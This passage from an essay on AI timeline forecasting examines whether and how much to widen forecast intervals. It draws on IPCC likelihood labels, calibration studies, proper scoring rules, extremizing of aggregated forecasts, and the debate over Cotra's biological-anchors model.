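Climate scientists have used a third method, which keeps the range but assigns it a lower probability. *Long-term Climate Change*, a chapter of the 2013 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), reports projections from a collection of climate models. In one mid-range scenario, the 5th to 95th percentiles of the models run from 1.1°C to 2.6°C of warming between 1986–2005 and the end of this century. If the models represented the world perfectly, that range would have a 90% chance of containing the outcome, which the IPCC calls "very likely". The IPCC instead called the range "likely", its term for a chance of at least 66%.

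*Implications of expert assessment of climate model (in)adequacy*, a briefing from the London School of Economics (LSE), explains that this means the IPCC's experts allowed about a one-in-four chance of an outcome outside the range for reasons the models leave out, on top of the one-in-ten chance the models give. If errors are normally distributed, lowering 90% to 66% amounts to a stretch factor of about 1.7. But the IPCC's scale has no step between those two levels, so the available labels partly determined the 66% figure. The label also doesn't show how the remaining third of the probability is distributed, and LSE warns that there may be a longer tail of high warming.

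The IPCC had good reason not to take the models' spread at face value. Research groups contribute models voluntarily, so the collection isn't a systematic sample of possible futures, and all the models share some weaknesses. The IPCC could still choose a new label because it had a separate check, the transient climate response, which is the amount of warming by the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled. Its likely range for this response, assessed from several lines of evidence, was close to the models' 5–95% range. In most scenarios, warming this century is roughly proportional to the extra heating that drives it, so uncertainty about the response carries over almost directly to uncertainty about temperature.

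Even so, the IPCC applied the new label only to global average temperature between about 2050 and 2100, with high confidence for the end of the century and medium confidence for the middle. It didn't extend the label to rainfall, and it gave no likely range beyond 2100 because there were too few simulations. It lowered its projection for 2016–2035 because other evidence pointed to temperatures somewhat cooler than the models' range. In the next assessment, the IPCC used observations to constrain the models, which narrowed their ranges. By then, outside evidence had justified widening, lowering and narrowing the models' ranges in different cases.

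An AI forecaster could copy the label by calling the range of 2 to 12.5 years a 50% interval. If misses are equally likely on both sides, this gives the same 25% chance of arrival within 2 years as the stretched forecast, without committing the forecaster to a new 10th or 90th percentile. Copying the reasoning behind the label is much harder, because it requires a quantity that largely determines the arrival date and that researchers can estimate without a timeline model. METR's rough estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing may be the closest available. If Tadepalli is right, even an exact figure for the automation of AI research would not determine when superintelligence arrives.

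### Where could a stretch factor for AI come from?

The results described in earlier sections give very different stretch factors when put into the formula.

| Forecasts | Stated confidence | Observed coverage | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment, one range per question | 80% | 39% | 2.5 |
| Same experiment, endpoints given separately | 80% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Executives on stock returns | 80% | 36% | 2.7 |
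| Weather forecasters on the next day's high | 75% | 79% | 0.9 |
| AI Digest survey, five AI benchmarks | 80% | 81% | 1.0 |
| AI Digest survey, revenue and public concern | 80% | 65% | 1.4 |

Laboratory experiments are the weakest source for a widening factor. The factor falls from 2.5 to 1.6 when the experimenter asks for the two ends of the range separately, so applying it to an AI forecast requires knowing how the forecaster produced the range. Most people in these experiments have thought about each question for only a moment, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland have worked on AGI dates for years. That makes a correction based on quick guesses hard to justify, although more thought doesn't guarantee a wider range.

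Experts in other fields make real forecasts, but how much their ranges need widening depends on the field. The weather forecasters' ranges were slightly too wide, while the executives' needed to be almost three times as wide. AGI forecasters are more like the executives, since they get little practice and the outcome depends on markets and politics. The economists whom the New York Fed studied may be a better guide, because their ranges needed widening by a factor of about 1.4 to 2 for horizons of one to two years but not for shorter ones. However, the study doesn't show whether the factor keeps growing over ten or twenty years. The executives' errors were also measured in percentage points of return, so the factor that corrects them may not be right for the logarithm of a waiting time.

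Resolved AI questions are the most relevant source for a widening factor. Epoch AI scored the AI Digest survey, whose overall coverage of 77% gives a factor of about 1.07. That would mean AI forecasters hardly need to widen their ranges, but a factor based on seven one-year outcomes is very unstable. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain five of seven results gets a factor of 1.2. With four results the factor would be 1.6, and with six it would be 0.9, which would make the ranges narrower. In other sets of AI forecasts, the misses were mostly on the side of faster progress, so a factor calculated from them would move the late end of a range even later, although the forecast dates were already too late.

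A better source would be a large set of 80% intervals for the dates of separate AI milestones, made three to ten years ahead. Even with 100 independent intervals, 50 of which contained the actual date, the forecasters' real coverage could plausibly be between 40% and 60%, which corresponds to widening factors from 2.4 down to 1.5. Intervals for AI milestones would not be fully independent, so the uncertainty would be larger.

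For now, the evidence from comparable forecasts can support widening a range by a factor between 1 and 2, but not much more. Widening is easiest to justify when the range comes from one fitted trend or one person's first guess, after any known bias in the dates has been corrected. Forecasters who have already allowed for mistakes in their models, or averaged their views with those of people who disagree, would be correcting for the same uncertainty twice if they widened their ranges again. For example, stretching Ord's interval of 3 to 100 years by a factor of 1.9 would make it about 10 months to 670 years.

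## What does uniform widening cost?

If every AI forecaster widened their ranges by the same factor, fewer outcomes would fall outside the ranges, but forecasts that needed no correction would become less useful. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the ranges are to be too narrow and whether they have faults that widening doesn't fix.

### Why calibration is not enough

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the aim of forecasting as making distributions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. In the paper's simulation, two imaginary weather forecasters predict the same quantity 10,000 times. The first centers each forecast using the current state of the atmosphere, while the second gives the same long-run distribution every time. About 90% of the outcomes fall inside each forecaster's 90% intervals,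 but the first forecaster's intervals are 3.29 units wide and the second's are 4.65.

Coverage alone can't separate these two forecasters, but the logarithmic score can. If f is the forecast's probability density and x is the outcome, the penalty is

S = −ln f(x)

Forecasters lower their penalty by concentrating probability near the outcome, and receive a large penalty if they concentrate it elsewhere. In the simulation, the average penalty was 1.41 for the forecaster who used current conditions and 1.75 for the other. The scoring rule is also proper, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Anyone who widens a range beyond their real uncertainty should therefore expect a worse score.

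### The price of a wrong correction

Suppose a forecast is a normal distribution with the right center, but its standard deviation is k times the true one. On average, its penalty exceeds that of a correct forecast by

C(k) = ln k + 1/(2k²) − 1/2

Widening an already correct forecast by a factor of 1.9 loses 0.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Leaving a forecast alone when it is 1.9 times too narrow loses 0.66 nats. If p is the chance that the forecast is too narrow by this factor, widening is better on average when 0.66p is greater than 0.28(1 − p), or when p is above about 30%. The same figures apply to AGI dates if the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed.

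| Stretch factor | Cost of widening a correct forecast | Cost of leaving a forecast this much too narrow | Widening pays if the chance of the fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 44% |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 37% |
| 1.9 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 30% |
| 2.7 | 0.56 | 2.15 | 21% |

A range that someone made up on the spot could easily pass the 30% threshold, but one that already allows for mistakes in the model probably wouldn't.

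A forecaster who is unsure whether the fault is present can also widen by less. At a 30% chance of the fault, full widening and no widening both have an expected loss of about 0.20 nats. The best single normal distribution has a stretch factor of √(1 + 0.3 × (1.9² − 1)), or about 1.34, and halves the expected loss to 0.10.

The 30% threshold depends on how heavily the logarithmic score penalizes surprises. Gneiting and colleagues also describe the continuous ranked probability score, which is less sensitive to extreme misses and is measured in the same unit as the forecast, such as years. It penalizes a wide distribution when a narrow one is correct exactly as much as the reverse, so full widening improves the expected score only if the original forecast is more likely than not to be too narrow. The logarithmic score suits readers who most fear dismissing the date that turns out to be right,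 while the continuous ranked probability score suits those whose losses grow with the number of years by which a forecast is off.

Both thresholds assume that the forecast has the right center. If the center is off by b true standard deviations, the cost becomes

C(k, b) = ln k + (1 + b²)/(2k²) − 1/2

A forecaster whose ranges have the right width but whose dates are 1.3 standard deviations too late loses 0.85 nats of expected log score. Widening the ranges by a factor of 1.9 reduces the loss to 0.51 nats, and the best possible widening leaves 0.49. Moving the dates 1.3 standard deviations earlier removes the loss, but moving them later by the same amount raises it to 3.38. Widening is therefore sensible for forecasters who suspect a bias but can't tell its direction, and a poor choice for those whose past misses were nearly all on one side.

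### Accuracy against informativeness

People often give ranges that are narrower than their beliefs because they want to be helpful. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster ran three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. A coarse estimate is more likely to be right but less informative, and they explain the rankings as a trade-off between the two. Yaniv and Foster (1997) later treat an estimate as a message to someone who has to make a decision. A forecaster who answers "between next year and 2126" is almost sure to be right but does little to help that person decide.

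This pressure seems strongest on people who know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise their answers would be, and found that they often gave answers that fell short of their own standard of confidence in order to be informative, especially when they knew little. Being allowed to answer "don't know" let them avoid this. An AI researcher with no settled view may similarly name a decade because "this century" sounds useless. A stretch factor is a crude remedy for that. It would be more direct to ask for the chance of arrival by several fixed years, since the researcher could then express doubt without giving a range that sounds uninformative.

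There is also direct evidence that forecasters' fine distinctions contain information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from the geopolitical tournament described in the first section to coarser categories. With three categories, for example, any forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They compared Brier scores (lower is better) before and after rounding.

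| Median increase in Brier score | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' percentages are large partly because their original errors were small. Still, rounding removed the most information from the best forecasts and hardly any from the weakest.

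Rounding only the most confident forecasts comes closer to deliberate widening. When Friedman and colleagues replaced every forecast in the lowest seventh of the probability scale with 7% and every forecast in the highest seventh with 93%, the median logarithmic score improved by 7.5% for forecasters as a whole. For superforecasters, the most accurate group, it got 55% worse. The forecasts were on yes-or-no questions that closed after 76 days on average, so the results don't show how much precision a forecast of the 2040s can support.

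### Averages that are already too cautious

The average of many people's probability estimates is often more accurate after an analyst pushes it toward 0 or 1, which is the opposite of widening. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give one reason in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*: near the ends of the scale, large errors can go in only one direction. Someone who should say 98% can say 88% but can't say 108%, so random error pulls the average, though not the median, toward the middle.

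The other reason is that people hold different information. In the section on disagreement, one calibrated doctor told every patient that the chance of disease was 10%, while another used a test and said 50% to patients who tested positive and 2.4% to those who tested negative. The average of their estimates is underconfident, even though both doctors are calibrated. It is 30% for patients who test positive, half of whom have the disease, and about 6% for those who test negative, of whom only about 2% do.

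The example also shows that pushing an estimate toward the nearer end of the scale, here zero, can be wrong. The 30% should rise to 50%, away from the 10% that both doctors would have given without a test. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes the correction as a move away from the prior probability. For a catastrophe with a low prior, that could mean raising an average of 5%.

Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove a similar result for forecasts of quantities, which would include dates. Suppose two people both start from 2050, and each finds separate evidence pointing to 2030 and trusts it as much as their starting point. Each then forecasts 2040, so their average is also 2040. Someone who had both pieces of evidence should forecast about 2037, with a range about 18% narrower than either person's.

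AI forecasters share much more of their evidence than this, and the right correction is hard to estimate even where data are plentiful. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* describes a common method that raises the average odds to a power, and cites values from 1.161 to 3.921 for geopolitical questions. The lowest power would turn an average of 70% into 73%, and the highest would turn it into 97%. No AGI forecasts have resolved, so nobody can estimate the right power for them. Even the direction of the correction is uncertain, which is a reason not to stretch a crowd's forecast by a factor taken from individuals.

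### One factor applied to different AI forecasts

The table applies the same correction to the August 2026 forecasts for an Automated Coder, which have very different ranges. It stretches each side of the waiting time by a factor of 1.9 on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecaster | Original 80% interval | After stretching by 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 to April 2030 | October 2026 to 2036 |
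| Lifland | June 2027 to October 2070 | November 2026 to about 2470 |

Stretching makes Lifland's range absurdly wide, while Kokotajlo's stays fairly narrow, even though he had allowed much less room for delay. Comparing the stretched ranges would not show which forecast was better supported. Because the factor widens each range in both directions, both forecasters would also have to give a 10% chance of arrival within about three months.

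Widening can also make a biased forecaster look calibrated. When forecast dates are 1.3 standard deviations too late, about half of the outcomes fall outside the 80% intervals, nearly all on the early side. Making the intervals 1.9 times as wide reduces that share to 13%. The intervals then contain 87% of outcomes, which makes the forecaster look slightly cautious. Ten forecasts would typically include one miss instead of five, too few to reveal a pattern, but the central dates would still be just as late. Compromise can also preserve bias, as when Todd set forecasts halfway between an old trend and a faster new one.

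Gneiting and colleagues recommend a check that catches this. For each forecast, the forecaster records the percentile at which the outcome fell. The ranges are probably too narrow if the percentiles cluster at both ends, too wide if they cluster in the middle, and biased if they lean to one side. Widening the ranges makes the lean less obvious but doesn't remove it.

### Is a wide forecast a modest one?

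A wide distribution can make strong claims even when it looks like an admission of ignorance. Yudkowsky (2021) makes this point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, using an imagined dialogue about Cotra's model, whose median was around 2050. A character named Humbali argues that Yudkowsky's earlier dates concentrate more probability in each year, so any doubt Yudkowsky has about his own views should move him toward the later, wider forecast.

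Yudkowsky answers with an even wider forecast. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone might put the median another 50,000 years away. That distribution is extremely spread out, but it gives about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Even Humbali admits that this would be overconfident. So the possibility of being wrong doesn't justify moving a forecast later, or toward any particular distribution, without a further reason to think that distribution is a good one to fall back on.

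Yudkowsky also objects to criticizing people merely because their ranges are narrower than one's own, since they may know more. This fits the standard definition of a good forecast, which *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) gives as sharpness subject to calibration "on the basis of the available information". But Yudkowsky expects people who claim such knowledge to also make bold predictions about the near future, which others can test.

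Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the funder that commissioned Cotra's report, argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targets assumptions the report explicitly does not make. His essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends using the model only to put rough limits on the date. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman added that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while human research labor had grown by only a few, so building a forecast around computing power was hardly arbitrary.

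These replies give reasons for taking Cotra's distribution seriously, which is what Yudkowsky said Humbali lacked, but they don't show that doubt alone favors it. Later events support Yudkowsky on the direction of the error. Astral Codex Ten now calls a forecast centered on the 2050s implausible, and anyone who adopted that forecast out of modesty in 2021 would have moved away from the dates that are typical today. Yudkowsky's specific guesses weren't reliable either. He suspected that scaling up the exact GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3. Models developed from that design have far surpassed GPT-3, though with training methods his guess didn't cover.

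A forecaster can still use a broad prior if its assumptions are visible. An Open Philanthropy report built one from reference classes, the time and effort already spent on AI research, and the fact that AGI had not yet arrived. It left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI so that readers could add it afterward. Readers who disagree with the result can point to the reference class they think is wrong, which they can't do when the only argument for a broad prior is a general appeal to humility.

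### Widening selectively

Forecasters can widen only the ranges that evidence suggests are too narrow. In the AI Digest survey, for example, the ranges for revenue and public concern were too narrow but those for benchmark scores weren't, and the economists the New York Fed studied were overconfident only when forecasting more than a year ahead. A forecaster could reasonably keep the same range for next year's benchmark scores and widen the range for AI's economic effects in 2035.

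The correction should also depend on who made the forecast. Friedman and colleagues found that the people whose forecasts lost the most accuracy from rounding tended to have better scores, more practice, training in probability and experience of working in teams. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for scores. A record of scored forecasts is therefore a stronger reason not to widen an AI expert's range than the expert's qualifications are.

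Widening a forecast matters only if it changes a decision, and often it won't. In Ord's example, a book needs five years to have an effect, and there is a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first. If the book would then be worthless, while a quick project would keep its full value either way, the book is the better choice when its value, given enough time, is more than 1.25 times the quick project's. Stretching Ord's forecast by a factor of 1.9 raises the chance of arrival within five years to about 33%, which raises that threshold to about 1.5 times.

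The extra width therefore changes the choice only for books worth between 1.25 and 1.5 times the alternative. In his Forethought essay, Ord says that a person's best option is quite often several times better than the next best. If the book is that much better, it is the better choice under both forecasts. Widening lowers the book's chance of being finished in time, although people usually cite broad timelines in favor of slow projects. The chance falls because five years is earlier than Ord's median, and it would rise for a project that would finish after the median.

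Forecasters who widen a range can publish the original beside it. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends something similar for probabilities. A person who thinks the chance of a famine declaration is 12% should give that number and say separately how easily it might change, instead of saying "pretty unlikely". For AGI, a forecaster might report a model's range of 2 to 12.5 years alongside a wider range of 1.5 to 17 years, which allows for a 30% chance that the model's ranges are 1.9 times too narrow.

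A forecaster who publishes the 30% can also say what would narrow the range again. Ranges that are 1.9 times too narrow contain the outcome 50% of the time instead of 80%. If the next five independent forecasts from the same forecasting model all fell inside their original 80% intervals, the chance of the fault would drop from 30% to about 4% by Bayes' rule, and the adjusted range would shrink to roughly 1.9 to 13 years. If only three did, the chance would rise to about 40% and the range would grow to roughly 1.4 to 18.5 years. If both misses were on the early side, the forecaster should also consider moving the dates. Five AI results that all depended on one new model would justify a smaller change, because they would not be independent.
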